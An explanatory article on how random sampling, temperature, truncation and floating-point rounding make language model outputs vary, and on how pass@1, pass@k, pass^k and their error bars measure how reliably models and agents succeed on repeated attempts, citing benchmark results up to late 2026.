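# Randomness in language model outputs and the limits of single-attempt correctness

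## How a language model produces an answer, and where chance enters

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Its developers train it on a very large body of writing, and usually train it further to follow instructions. It answers a question by continuing the text from where the question ends. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all work this way. They normally pick each small piece of the continuation at random, with some pieces much more likely than others. Someone who sends the same model the same mathematics problem twice may therefore get a correct solution the first time and a wrong one the second.

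An *attempt* is one complete run of a model on a task, ending in one answer. Research papers also call this a sample, rollout or trial. A single attempt shows one of the many answers the model could have given, and reveals little about how often the model would give the others.

### Tokens, scores and the draw

The pieces are tokens: short strings of characters, often a whole common word, sometimes a fragment of a rarer one, a digit or a punctuation mark. Each model has a fixed vocabulary of them. At every step the model takes in all the text so far and computes one number, a score or *logit*, for every token in the vocabulary, which makes tens of thousands of candidates, as Awad, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Sampling*, note. A formula with the name *softmax* then turns the scores into probabilities:

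P(i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the score of token i, the sum in the denominator runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is the *temperature*, a setting that spreads or sharpens the probabilities. The exponential makes every value positive, and the division makes them add up to one. A random number generator draws one token according to these probabilities, the program appends it to the text, and the model computes new scores for the longer text. This repeats until the program draws a special token that marks the end or the text reaches a length limit. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on all the text before it, as *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) sets out.

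So the model proper, up to the point where it has its scores, is only arithmetic. The deliberate chance enters at the draw.

To see how one draw can affect an answer, suppose a model is asked what a coat cost before a 20% discount brought its price down to $40. The right answer is $50, since 40 is 80% of 50. The model has already written "To find the original price, take 40", and only three tokens have a realistic chance of coming next, with invented scores of 2, 1 and 0. At temperature 1, the exponentials of these scores are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the first token has a probability of 7.39 / 11.11, or 66.5%.

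| Next token | Score | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 1.5 | How the solution goes on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "divided" | 2 | 86.7% | 66.5% | 56.3% | 40 ÷ 0.8 = 50 |
| "plus" | 1 | 11.7% | 24.5% | 28.9% | 40 + 8 = 48 |
| "minus" | 0 | 1.6% | 9.0% | 14.8% | 40 − 8 = 32 |

A temperature of 0.5 doubles the gaps between the scores, which makes the highest-scoring token more likely to be drawn; a temperature of 1.5 shrinks the gaps, which gives the other tokens a better chance. Once the model draws "plus", that word becomes part of the text it has to continue, and the natural continuation is to work out 20% of 40 and add it. Every later step can be correct, including 40 plus 8 equals 48, but the answer is still wrong because of one token near the beginning.

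Most draws do much less damage. Whether a solution begins "To find" or "To get" hardly matters. *Efficient Test-Time Inference via Deterministic Exploration of Truncated Decoding Trees* (Li, Zenn and colleagues, 2026) treats the possible answers to a question as a tree that branches wherever more than one token is plausible. The researchers forced the model down an alternative branch, let it continue, and stopped it as soon as it repeated ten tokens in a row from a neighbouring branch. More than 85% of the stopped branches would have ended in the same final answer. That figure covers only branches that had already begun repeating another, so it doesn't measure the share of all draws that are harmless.

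### Cutting off the unlikely tokens

Tens of thousands of improbable tokens can have a significant combined probability, so random draws over a long answer will occasionally select one that makes no sense. Most systems therefore discard some candidates before drawing. *Top-k* truncation keeps the k most probable tokens. *Top-p*, or nucleus, truncation keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. A newer rule, *min-p*, keeps every token whose probability is at least a fixed fraction of the most probable token's. The software then rescales the remaining probabilities so that they again add up to one.

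In the coat example at temperature 1, top-p with a threshold of 0.8 keeps "divided" and "plus", which together hold 91%, and drops "minus". This raises the chance of the right token, "divided", from 66.5% to 73.1%. At temperature 0.5, "divided" reaches the threshold on its own, so the model always picks it at that step. Settings used in practice are similar. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct comes with a temperature of 0.7, a top-k of 20 and a top-p of 0.8, according to Awad and colleagues. They describe top-p values between 0.8 and 0.95 as common.

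Truncation gives any token below the cutoff a probability of exactly zero. If a correct solution can be reached only through such a token, no number of attempts will produce one.

### Why taking the top token does not make an answer right

The obvious way to remove the randomness is to choose the most probable token every time. This is *greedy decoding*. People also call it temperature 0, because the top token's probability approaches 100% as the temperature falls towards zero. In the coat example, it gives $50 on every attempt.

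But that depends on the invented scores. If "plus" scored 2 and "divided" scored 1, greedy decoding would return $48 on every attempt, whereas sampling at temperature 1 would still reach $50 about a quarter of the time. A low temperature makes the highest-scoring word more likely to be chosen, even when that word leads to a wrong answer.

Greedy decoding can miss the answer to which the model assigns the highest probability. Suppose the first token is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4, and the best continuation has probability 0.5 after A and 0.9 after B. Greedy decoding chooses A and produces a text with probability 0.30, while the best text starting with B has probability 0.36. Even a search that found the single most probable text might miss the most probable answer, because many different texts can end in the same answer. An answer with fifty plausible derivations may have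 a higher total probability than an answer with a single, more probable derivation. The most probable answer can also be false.

Temperature 0 can also cause problems in practice. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) tested many models on questions about long documents at temperatures of 0, 0.4, 0.7 and 1. Temperature 0 did not always give the best accuracy, and it made endless repetition more frequent. Of ten models with a noticeable repetition problem, eight exceeded the length limit less often with each increase in temperature. Qwen3 Next 80B-A3B failed in this way on 4.8% of its answers at temperature 0 when the documents were around 200,000 tokens long, but never when they were 32,000 tokens long. Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* also advises leaving the temperature at 1, and warns that lower values may cause loops or worse results on complex mathematics.

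Many current models no longer let the user control these settings. Google ignores temperature, top-p and top-k for Gemini 3.6 Flash and all later models, and plans to reject requests that contain them. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, lists the same three settings as removed in Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. The change can be easy to miss. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), a field experiment in which language models sat a graduate economics examination, set the temperature to zero on every call and found that OpenAI's reasoning models accepted the setting without an error but kept sampling at their internal default. DeepSeek's documentation describes the same behaviour. It is therefore worth checking that such a model applies a temperature of 0 before relying on the setting to make its answers repeatable.

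### Why identical requests differ even at temperature 0

Even where temperature 0 does work, it often gives different text for the same prompt. Picking the largest number in a list involves no chance; the differences come from how computers add numbers.

A computer stores a limited number of digits and rounds after each operation, so the order in which it adds numbers can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, because the 0.1 is lost to rounding, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. Computing each of a model's scores requires many sums. The graphics processors (GPUs) that run the model split long sums into portions, compute these in parallel and then combine the results, so a different split changes the order of addition.

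On public services, the split seems to change from one request to the next because the *batch* changes. To keep the hardware busy, a server processes several users' requests together, and the GPU's programs choose how to split a sum according to how many requests there are. Another user's request that arrives at the same moment can therefore alter the last digits of someone's scores. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) gives this explanation. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives another common one, that results arrive in whatever order the processor's parallel threads happen to finish. *Defeating Nondeterminism* disputes this, reporting that the same matrix multiplication, repeated a thousand times on a GPU, gives bit-for-bit identical results, and that the operations a model needs to compute its scores do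 not depend on which thread finishes first. The experiments by Yuan and colleagues also fit the batch explanation, since they varied the batch size and the hardware and did not merely repeat one configuration.

Thinking Machines Lab measured the effect on Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct, a large open model. It generated 1,000 answers to the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" at temperature 0, each 1,000 tokens long, and got 80 different texts. The most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were the same for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". After the lab replaced the GPU programs with *batch-invariant* ones, which add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

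Yuan and colleagues tested whether rounding changes which problems a model solves, as well as how it words its answers. They ran four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on five mathematics and programming tests with greedy decoding, under twelve configurations that combined two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. They repeated this in three number formats. BF16, a common choice for running models, keeps 7 binary digits of precision, FP16 keeps 10 and FP32 keeps 23. In BF16, the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on AIME 2024, a competition with 30 problems, had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the twelve configurations. In FP32 the standard deviation was zero. The same model varied by only about one point on MATH500, a test with 500 problems, so part of the variation on AIME comes from its small size (one problem is worth 3.3 points). Still, over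 90% of the model's MATH500 solutions diverged at some point in BF16, compared with 2.2% in FP32. The two models that did not write long workings varied less, with standard deviations under 2 points on AIME.

A small change in the last digits can flip a choice only where two tokens are almost tied. At one point where Yuan and colleagues saw two runs diverge, the first run had "know" ahead of "have" by 49.75% to 43.91%, and the second had "have" ahead by 46.65% to 46.64%. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (Du, Khan and colleagues, 2026) compared BF16 with FP16 on the same hardware, using TinyLlama, a very small model, on 100 school mathematics problems. The outputs diverged on 59 problems, and in 30 of those the top two scores were exactly equal at the point of divergence. Where the outputs agreed, the typical gap between the top two scores was about 5.9.

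Once one token differs, the two texts diverge quickly because every later score depends on that token. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran requests to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct alone and then again alongside other traffic. The two outputs typically matched for hundreds of tokens before the first mismatch and for almost none after it.

The effect on correctness depends on the task. Du and colleagues found that switching Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct's format changed whether it answered correctly on 19% of the school mathematics problems. On a test of short programs, the two versions of the model produced the same text in only 26.2% of cases, but both passed or both failed in 97.6%. Nearly all these accuracy figures come from small open models, and the effect may well differ in size for the largest current models.

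### What it costs to make outputs repeatable

The fix from Thinking Machines Lab slowed a test workload from 26 seconds to 42. The developers of SGLang, an open program for serving models, built on that fix and reduced the average slowdown to about 34%, according to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025). In their tests, the normal mode gave as many as 18 different outputs over 50 trials, and the deterministic mode gave one. SGLang also accepts a *seed*, a number that fixes the sequence of random draws, so users can exactly replay even an attempt at a temperature above 0. The order of addition also depends on how many GPUs share a model. In *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025) present GPU programs that remove this source of variation.

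Work in 2026 has focused mostly on reducing the slowdown caused by making answers repeatable. Gond and colleagues showed that one request for a repeatable answer, in a batch of eleven, could cut the whole server's output from 931 tokens a second to 415. Their system generates text at full speed, recomputes recent tokens in blocks of a fixed size, and goes back to the last matching token if it finds a difference. More than half of requests never need to go back. *CoRun* (2026) uses padding for a similar purpose, relying on the fact that most standard GPU programs already give a request the same result anywhere in a batch if the batch size stays the same.

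Higher precision also helps. Full FP32 roughly doubles memory use and running time compared with BF16. Yuan and colleagues therefore proposed storing the model in 16 bits and converting each part to FP32 only when the computation reaches it, which saves about a third of the memory. Du and colleagues recompute only the last layer, and only when the top two scores are nearly tied. This raised exact agreement between formats by 22 to 36 percentage points on one type of GPU while adding less than 4% to the delay, but the benefit disappeared at batches of eight or more.

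Reproducible outputs are useful for debugging, audits and training, but they don't make a model more accurate, because it can reproduce a wrong answer just as exactly as a right one. To measure how good a model is, Yuan and colleagues recommend sampling many answers at a temperature above 0, if there is computing power to spare, and reporting the average accuracy with error bars. For the model whose greedy accuracy on AIME had varied by 9 points, the average over 64 sampled attempts varied by about 0.4 points between configurations.

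### Reasoning models, agents and the success rate

The coat problem took one line, but the models that people now use for hard problems write far more. Developers train a *reasoning model* to write out long working before its final answer. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, for example, has five levels of reasoning effort and can produce up to 128,000 tokens in one response, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page. Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* states that users of that model cannot switch the working off. Longer working contains many more draws, which gives the model more chances to make a mistake but also room to correct it. A model that has arrived at $48 for the coat may check the result, find that 20% off $48 is $38.40, and start again. The chance of a correct final answer is therefore not the same as the chance of any particular token.

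An *agent* is a model that works on a task over many steps by calling tools, such as a search engine or a program that runs code, and reading the results. Here an attempt covers the whole run, with every tool call in it. Chance can now enter from outside too: a website may be down, or a search may return different pages on another day. (How errors add up over many steps is a large subject of its own.)

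For all these systems, the *success rate* of a problem, written p, is the probability that one attempt at it is correct. In the coat example at temperature 1, with nothing truncated and no later corrections, p is 66.5%. For a real problem, nobody can add up the probabilities of every text that ends in the right answer, so testers estimate p as the fraction of attempts that are correct. If 14 out of 20 are correct, the estimate is 70%. Changing the model, prompt, settings or tools can change p, even for the same problem. The usual test scores, such as pass@k (at least one of k attempts is correct) and pass^k (all k are correct), build on p.

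If a model's chance of solving a problem on a single attempt, p, is 30%, it will often fail, but another attempt may well succeed, and the remaining task is to recognise the correct answer. If p is zero, further attempts only produce more wrong answers, and the model needs better information, tools or training. Without truncation, softmax gives every token some probability, so almost any answer is possible in principle, but p may be so small that a billion attempts would not produce a correct one. A few failures do not show that p is zero. If p is 5%, the model will fail twenty times in a row about 36% of the time.

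An average score doesn't show whether a model fails the same problems every time or fails each problem some of the time. A model that always solves half the problems on a test and never solves the rest scores 50%. A model with a 50% chance of solving each problem on any attempt also scores 50% on average. With ten attempts per problem and a way to tell which answers are right, the second model would score nearly 100%, while the first would stay at 50%.

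## Measuring how often one attempt succeeds

To estimate a problem's success rate, p, a tester must repeat the attempt with the same model version, prompt, sampling settings, tools and rule for marking answers. Each attempt starts with no memory of earlier ones. For each problem, the tester records the number of attempts, n, and the number that were correct, c.

The marking rule needs some care, because an apparent failure may not be the model's fault. Zhou, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy, Stability, and Repeated-Run Reliability of Large Language Models*, gave 100 programming problems to 16 models, five times each. They counted a program that crashed or ran out of time as wrong. They saved every output before testing it, so that a fault at the company serving the model was less likely to be marked as a wrong answer. A problem that no attempt solves may also contain a mistake. Yao,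 Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, tested agents on customers' requests to a shop or an airline. They had one model attempt each shop task more than 40 times, then checked by hand every task with a zero or low success rate.

### Three numbers from the same attempts

The two counts give three estimates. C(a, b) stands for the number of ways to choose b items out of a.

pass@1 = c / n

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

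pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

The simplest measure, pass@1, estimates how often a single attempt is correct. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct, which matters to someone who can check the answers and keep a good one. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced a way to estimate pass@k. Yao and colleagues added pass^k, the chance that all k attempts are correct, because a company whose agent handles thousands of similar refunds needs it to get every one right.

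Suppose 12 of 20 attempts at a problem are correct, and k is 5. Then pass@1 is 12/20, or 60%. There are 15,504 ways to pick five attempts out of the 20. In 56 of them, all five are wrong, so pass@5 is 1 − 56/15,504, or 99.6%. In 792 of them, all five are correct, so pass^5 is 792/15,504, or 5.1%. The model is therefore very likely to solve this problem at least once in five attempts, but unlikely to solve it all five times.

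Raising 0.6 to the fifth power gives 7.8% instead of 5.1%. This shortcut would be right if p were known to be exactly 60%, but the tester has only an estimate, and the result is too high on average. For example, if p is 50%, the true value of pass^2 is 25%. A tester who makes two attempts will see no correct answers a quarter of the time, one correct answer half the time, and two a quarter of the time. Squaring c/n gives 0, 25% and 100% in these cases, for a weighted average of 37.5%. The formula above gives 0, 0 and 100%, for a weighted average of 25%. The shortcut overestimates because it in effect uses the same correct attempt twice. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, show that it overestimates pass^k on average unless p is 0 or 1. For the same reason, the matching shortcut for pass@k, 1 − (1 − c/n)^k, is too low on average.

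The number of attempts n must be at least k, and preferably much larger. Chen and colleagues made 200 attempts per problem to estimate pass@k for k up to 100.

### What an average hides

For a whole test, the tester computes each number problem by problem and then averages. The order matters for models like the two compared earlier, which have the same average but fail in different ways:

| | Always solves 60% of the problems, never the rest | Solves every problem 60% of the time |
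|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 60% | 60% |
| pass@8 | 60% | 99.9% |
| pass^8 | 60% | 1.7% |

Raising the overall average of 60% to the eighth power gives 1.7% for both models, which is badly wrong for the one on the left.

Real models fall between these extremes. In 2024, GPT-4o solved about 61% of τ-bench's shop tasks on a single attempt, and its pass^8 was about 25%. If every task had had a success rate of 61%, pass^8 would have been about 2%. So GPT-4o could do some tasks dependably, but a large part of its score came from tasks it solved only some of the time.

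Zhou and colleagues found the same gap in all their models. It was largest for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which solved 53.8% of problems on an average attempt but only 36% on all five. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved nearly as many on an average attempt, 52.8%, but 43% on all five. Claude's seven-point lead on all five attempts could be partly luck, since there were only 100 problems. The gap tends to be small for very weak and very strong models, because their success rate on most problems is near 0 or 1.

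Two versions of a model can also differ in pass@1 but hardly at all in pass@k. Milletarì and Kundu compared Qwen-3.8-27b before and after additional training with reinforcement learning, on about 500 office and customer-service tasks. The training raised pass@1 by 4 to 15 percentage points, depending on the type of business, but pass@20 was almost the same for both versions. The training seems mainly to have made the model more reliable at tasks it could already solve occasionally.

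### Error bars

Every one of these estimates has an error. For the problem with 12 correct attempts out of 20, the standard error of p is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 20), or 11 percentage points, so p could plausibly be anywhere from about 39% to 81%. (If all 20 attempts are correct, the same formula gives an error of zero, which obviously doesn't prove that the model never fails.)

The score on a whole test has two sources of error. The model may be lucky or unlucky in its attempts, and the test's problems may happen to be easier or harder than the larger pool of similar problems the tester cares about. More attempts per problem reduce only the first source of error.

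To see how much they help, let μ be the average success rate over the whole pool. One attempt at a randomly chosen problem is correct with probability μ, so its variance is μ(1 − μ). This is the sum of two parts:

μ(1 − μ) = V + W

V is the variance of p between problems, and W is the average of p(1 − p), the variance within a problem. Two attempts at the same problem have the same p, and this is the only thing that makes them alike, so their covariance is V and their correlation is

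r = V / (μ(1 − μ))

If all problems are equally hard for the model, r is 0. If the model solves each problem either always or never, r is 1. Averaging n attempts at a problem divides W by n but leaves V unchanged, so the variance becomes

V + W/n = μ(1 − μ) × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

This equals the variance from n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent attempts, each at a different problem. That number of attempts is called the *effective number of samples*. As n grows, it approaches but never exceeds 1/r. Bay and Yearick (2026) point out in *When More Sampling Hurts* that survey statisticians have long used the same formula for interviews with several members of one household.

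| Attempts per problem | Effective number if r = 1/3 | Effective number if r = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.33 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 2.5 | 1.82 |
| 100 | 2.94 | 1.98 |
| no limit | 3 | 2 |

If problems' success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, r is 1/3. Miller (2024) works through this example in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. Bay and Yearick measured r on existing records of two Llama 3 models, which had made 10,000 attempts at each problem in two mathematics tests, and found values between 0.41 and 0.61. For estimating the average score, 10,000 attempts at a problem were therefore worth about two.

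Testing more problems usually gives a more precise estimate than repeating the same ones. Suppose a tester can run 1,000 attempts, the average success rate μ is 60%, and the correlation r between attempts at the same problem is 0.5. One attempt at each of 1,000 problems gives a standard error of 1.5 percentage points, compared with 3.6 points for ten attempts at each of 100 problems.

The answer changes if the tester cares only about those 100 problems, perhaps because they are the jobs a company wants done. V then no longer contributes to the standard error, which falls to 1.1 points for the second plan, and more attempts can bring it as close to zero as the tester wants. Attempts at many different problems also give very little information about any single one, so a tester who wants pass^k or a list of unreliable tasks has to attempt each problem repeatedly. *Identical Runs, Different Results*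 (2026) took this to an extreme, using a single programming task and 52 attempts for each pairing of an agent and a model.

The simplest correct way to get an error bar, which Miller recommends, is to compute c/n for each problem, take the standard deviation of these fractions, and divide it by the square root of the number of problems. A common error is to treat every attempt as a separate problem. In a simulation by Milletarì and Kundu with 20 tasks and 20 attempts at each, this gave a standard error of 2.5 points when the correct figure was 7.3. The standard error also comes out too small when related questions are treated as independent. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and Miller found that accounting for this grouping tripled the standard error.

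Lowering the temperature isn't a good way to get a steadier score. It may reduce W, but it increases V by pushing each problem's success rate towards 0 or 1. In Miller's example of true-or-false questions with evenly spread success rates, going to temperature 0 triples V, from 1/12 to 1/4. It can also change the score itself, because the tester is then measuring a different system. If the success rates are spread evenly between 1/3 and 1, the average is 67% with normal sampling and 75% at temperature 0.

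### Comparing two models

When two models are tested on the same problems, part of the error cancels in the comparison, because a hard set of problems lowers both scores. The tester should therefore subtract the scores problem by problem and compute the standard error of the differences. This removes much of the variance between problems (V), so the variance between attempts at the same problem (W) makes up more of what is left. Repeating attempts therefore reduces the error by a larger proportion than it does for a single score.

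Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared models in pairs on many tests and found that random variation between attempts usually added more noise than the choice of problems. On HumanEval, a programming test with 164 problems, two models that score near 50% must differ by about 11 percentage points for the difference to be statistically significant, if each makes one attempt per problem and the tester compares only their total scores. Comparing the results problem by problem reduces this threshold to 8 points, and also averaging over many attempts reduces it to between 2 and 4.

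Bay and Yearick's advice to add problems may seem to conflict with this, but it depends on whether more problems are available. Miller gives a formula for the number of problems needed to detect a difference of a given size. Suppose both models have evenly spread success rates, with a correlation of 0.5 between them, and the tester wants an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 3 points at the usual 5% significance level. This takes about 3,600 problems with one attempt each, or about 1,000 problems with ten attempts each. The first plan needs far fewer attempts, but most tests of agents have a few hundred problems at most, and then repeating them is the only option left. Even with unlimited attempts, the tester would need about 730 problems. (Miller's own figure for this last case is 969, because the paper puts the variance of the difference at 1/9, while its assumptions give 1/12.)

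Adding problems to a test doesn't make every comparison reliable. An agent consists of a model and a *scaffold*, the software that gives the model its tools and passes back the results. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) analysed 22 tests of agents in *Agent Evaluation Reliability* and estimated how reliably each one ranks them, on a scale from 0 to 1. Rankings of complete agents scored above 0.93. Rankings of the models themselves, regardless of scaffold, scored from 0.15 to 0.84, because some models do much better in one scaffold than in another. Where the main problem was that too few scaffolds had been tested, even an infinite number of similar tasks would have raised the score by less than 0.1.

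### How much single-run scores vary

Many published scores come from one *run*, meaning one attempt at every problem in a test. Several groups have repeated such runs to see how much the score varies.

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks in which an agent must fix a real fault in open-source software and automatic tests check the result. They combined three open models with two scaffolds and two temperature settings, and ran each of the twelve combinations ten times, for 60,000 attempts in total. For each combination, the best and worst of the ten runs differed by between 2.2 and 6.0 percentage points. The standard deviation was typically 1.5 points, which is about what the formulas above predict. For an agent with an average score of 34.4%, 500 tasks and r = 0.5, the formulas give 1.5 points, and Bjarnason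 and colleagues measured 1.5 for such an agent.

Results still varied between runs at temperature 0. In one pair of runs at that setting, Qwen3-32B wrote the same 93 tokens about a task in the web framework Django before the outputs diverged. In one run, it searched for the relevant code in a single file, put its change in the wrong place and failed. In the other, it searched a whole directory and succeeded. *WatchPoint* (2026) found a similar effect in web development, where 11.5% of 980 tasks passed once and failed once across two runs with identical settings at temperature 0.

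A standard deviation of 1.5 points is large compared with the improvements researchers report. *SERA* (2026) ran 78 versions of its coding-agent experiments three times each and found a median standard deviation of 1.2 points, and it noted that papers in the field typically claim gains of 1 to 3 points. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a gain of 2 points takes about 9 runs of each agent, and a gain of 1 point about 36. These calculations account only for random variation between attempts, so that many runs can show whether an agent is better at those 500 tasks, but not whether it is better at fixing software in general.

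Newer agents vary by similar amounts. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026) reports standard deviations from 0.87 to 4 points on parts of SWE-bench Verified and its harder successor, SWE-bench Pro. In *Accelerate Bench* (2026), where agents make programs run faster, the standard deviation over three runs was between 0.6 and 3.9 points, depending on the agent. Results on individual tasks varied much more, but these differences partly cancelled out in the total. The same happened in *AgentLens* (2026), where the overall quality score had a standard deviation of less than 1 point out of 100 over five runs of the model GLM-5.1. The agent passed 15 of the 32 test scenarios every time, failed one every time, and had mixed results on the other 16.

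Whether luck changes a ranking depends on how close the models' scores are. Alvarado Gonzalez, Bruno Hernandez and colleagues (2025), in *Do Repetitions Matter?*, tested eight models on 105 mathematics problems, three times in each of four conditions. Of the 12 single-run rankings, 10 put at least one pair of models in a different order from the three runs combined. The disagreement was smaller than this suggests, because one swap among the 28 pairs of models was enough for a ranking to count. The clear differences between models remained statistically significant in every run. Adding a second run removed about 83% of the swaps, but the standard error was only 5% smaller with three runs than with one, as expected given the high correlation between runs (0.48 to 0.86).

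Results from late 2026 show the same pattern. In *Accelerate Bench*, the same agents came first, second and last out of eight in all three runs, and only close neighbours in between changed places. In *EvoWeb* (2026), a test of building web applications, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored only 0.001 apart, while each varied by about 0.025 from run to run, so their order meant nothing. The gaps between stronger and weaker groups of models were 0.05 or more, which is harder to attribute to chance.

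Some test organisers now require repeated attempts. According to *DeltaSelect* (2026), the public leaderboard for Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests agents that work through a command line, accepts only entries with at least five attempts per task.

### Common mistakes in reported scores

The most common mistake is to report pass@1 from a single run without saying so. One run gives a fair estimate, but readers can't tell how far to trust it unless they know there was only one. Reporting the best of several runs is worse because it inflates the score. Over ten runs at temperature 0, one agent that Bjarnason and colleagues tested averaged 63.8% on SWE-bench Verified, but its best run reached 66.6%.

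Pass@k overstates what a user will get unless someone can pick out the correct attempt whenever there is one. In 2021, Chen and colleagues' model Codex-S solved 37.7% of the HumanEval problems with one attempt. With 100 attempts, at least one was correct for 77.5% of the problems. They also tried choosing one of the 100 without running the tests, by taking the attempt whose tokens had the highest average log-probability. That attempt was correct for 44.5% of the problems, which is close to what a user with no way of checking the programs would have got.

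Comparisons also go wrong when models have unequal budgets. In one of the scaffolds that Bjarnason and colleagues used, DeepSWE-preview and Devstral-2 were nearly level on single attempts, at 34.4% and 34.9%. DeepSWE-preview's pass@5 was 52.9%, so comparing that figure with Devstral-2's pass@1 would show a false lead of 18 points. Token limits can differ too. Zhou and colleagues allowed most models 4,096 tokens per answer, but gave o4-mini 16,384 and the reasoning version of Gemini 2.5 Flash 24,576. Reasoning models need room for their working, but the extra tokens may explain some of the difference in scores. A score is easier to interpret if it comes with the number of attempts, the token limit, the reasoning effort and the scaffold.

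## How reliable current models are when the same task is repeated

In July 2025, when the research institute Epoch AI launched the hardest tier of its mathematics test FrontierMath, the best model scored about 5%. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Epoch AI then declared the tier saturated, meaning too easy to tell the best models apart. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra 50 unpublished physics research calculations, each of which would typically take a world expert up to a day. It got 49 of the final answers right, for under $3 each on average. Several answers looked wrong at first because the human solutions contained errors.

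If these scores come from one attempt per problem, they suggest that repeated attempts at the same problem would usually all succeed. With an average success rate of 98%, four attempts at a randomly chosen problem will all be correct at least 92% of the time, because each attempt adds at most 2 percentage points to the chance of a failure. But a score of 49 out of 50 is only a rough estimate of that rate, and is compatible with a true average from about 90% to nearly 100%.

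Success is much less certain on open research problems. In October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) reports that the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, so it solved or made progress on about 9% of them.

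"Mostly a single prompt" means that people rarely guided the model over several rounds, but it leaves the number of attempts unknown. One prompt can start many attempts in parallel, with software choosing which to keep, and OpenAI could also have sent the same prompt many times. The 9% may therefore be closer to a pass@k with an unknown k than to pass@1. It also counts partial progress as success. There were almost two manuscripts per problem, which could mean several attempts at some problems or several results from one attempt.

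### Easy questions and sixteen correct answers in a row

Models that solve research problems still get some easy questions wrong. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic on 544 such questions. More than half include a picture. One asks how many of the coffee mugs in the foreground have no steam rising from them. Others ask the model to sort a list, follow a formatting rule or edit a string of letters.

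The questions form 136 families, each with an original and three variants that keep the same logic but change the names, order or layout. The researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, gave each original to four people and kept the family only if at least three solved it, usually in about a minute. Each model attempted every question six times, without tools.

The strictest measure, *family pass^4*, is the chance that a model answers all four questions in a family correctly on four attempts each, or 16 attempts in all. The researchers estimated pass^4 for each question with the formula given earlier and multiplied the four results. This makes the measure very sensitive to single mistakes. If a model gets 23 of its 24 attempts in a family right, the question with the mistake has a pass^4 of 5/15, so the family scores only 33%.

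| Model, at its highest tested effort | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass^4 | Family pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 98.4% | 95.8% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 97.9% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 98.0% | 94.9% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 97.0% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 95.3% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
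| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 94.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 83.6% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

Small differences between models on single attempts become large ones on families of questions. Claude Opus 5.5 is 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on pass@1 and 29.4 points behind on family pass^4. For the best models, most of the drop from pass@1 to family pass^4 comes from combining four different questions, and much less comes from repeating the same question. GPT-6.2 Astra's pass^4 on a single question is only 0.3 points below its pass@1. Four unrelated questions, each with a pass^4 of 97.5%, would give a family pass^4 of 90%, close to the measured 92.4%. For the twelve best models, the measured figure was only 2 to 8 points higher than it would be for unrelated questions, so a model that fails one question will often succeed on the other three in the family.

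### Failures that recur and failures that come and go

Averaged over the 18 models, about half of the shortfall in family pass^4 came from questions that a model got wrong on all six attempts, and about half came from questions that it got right on only some attempts, where a retry may help.

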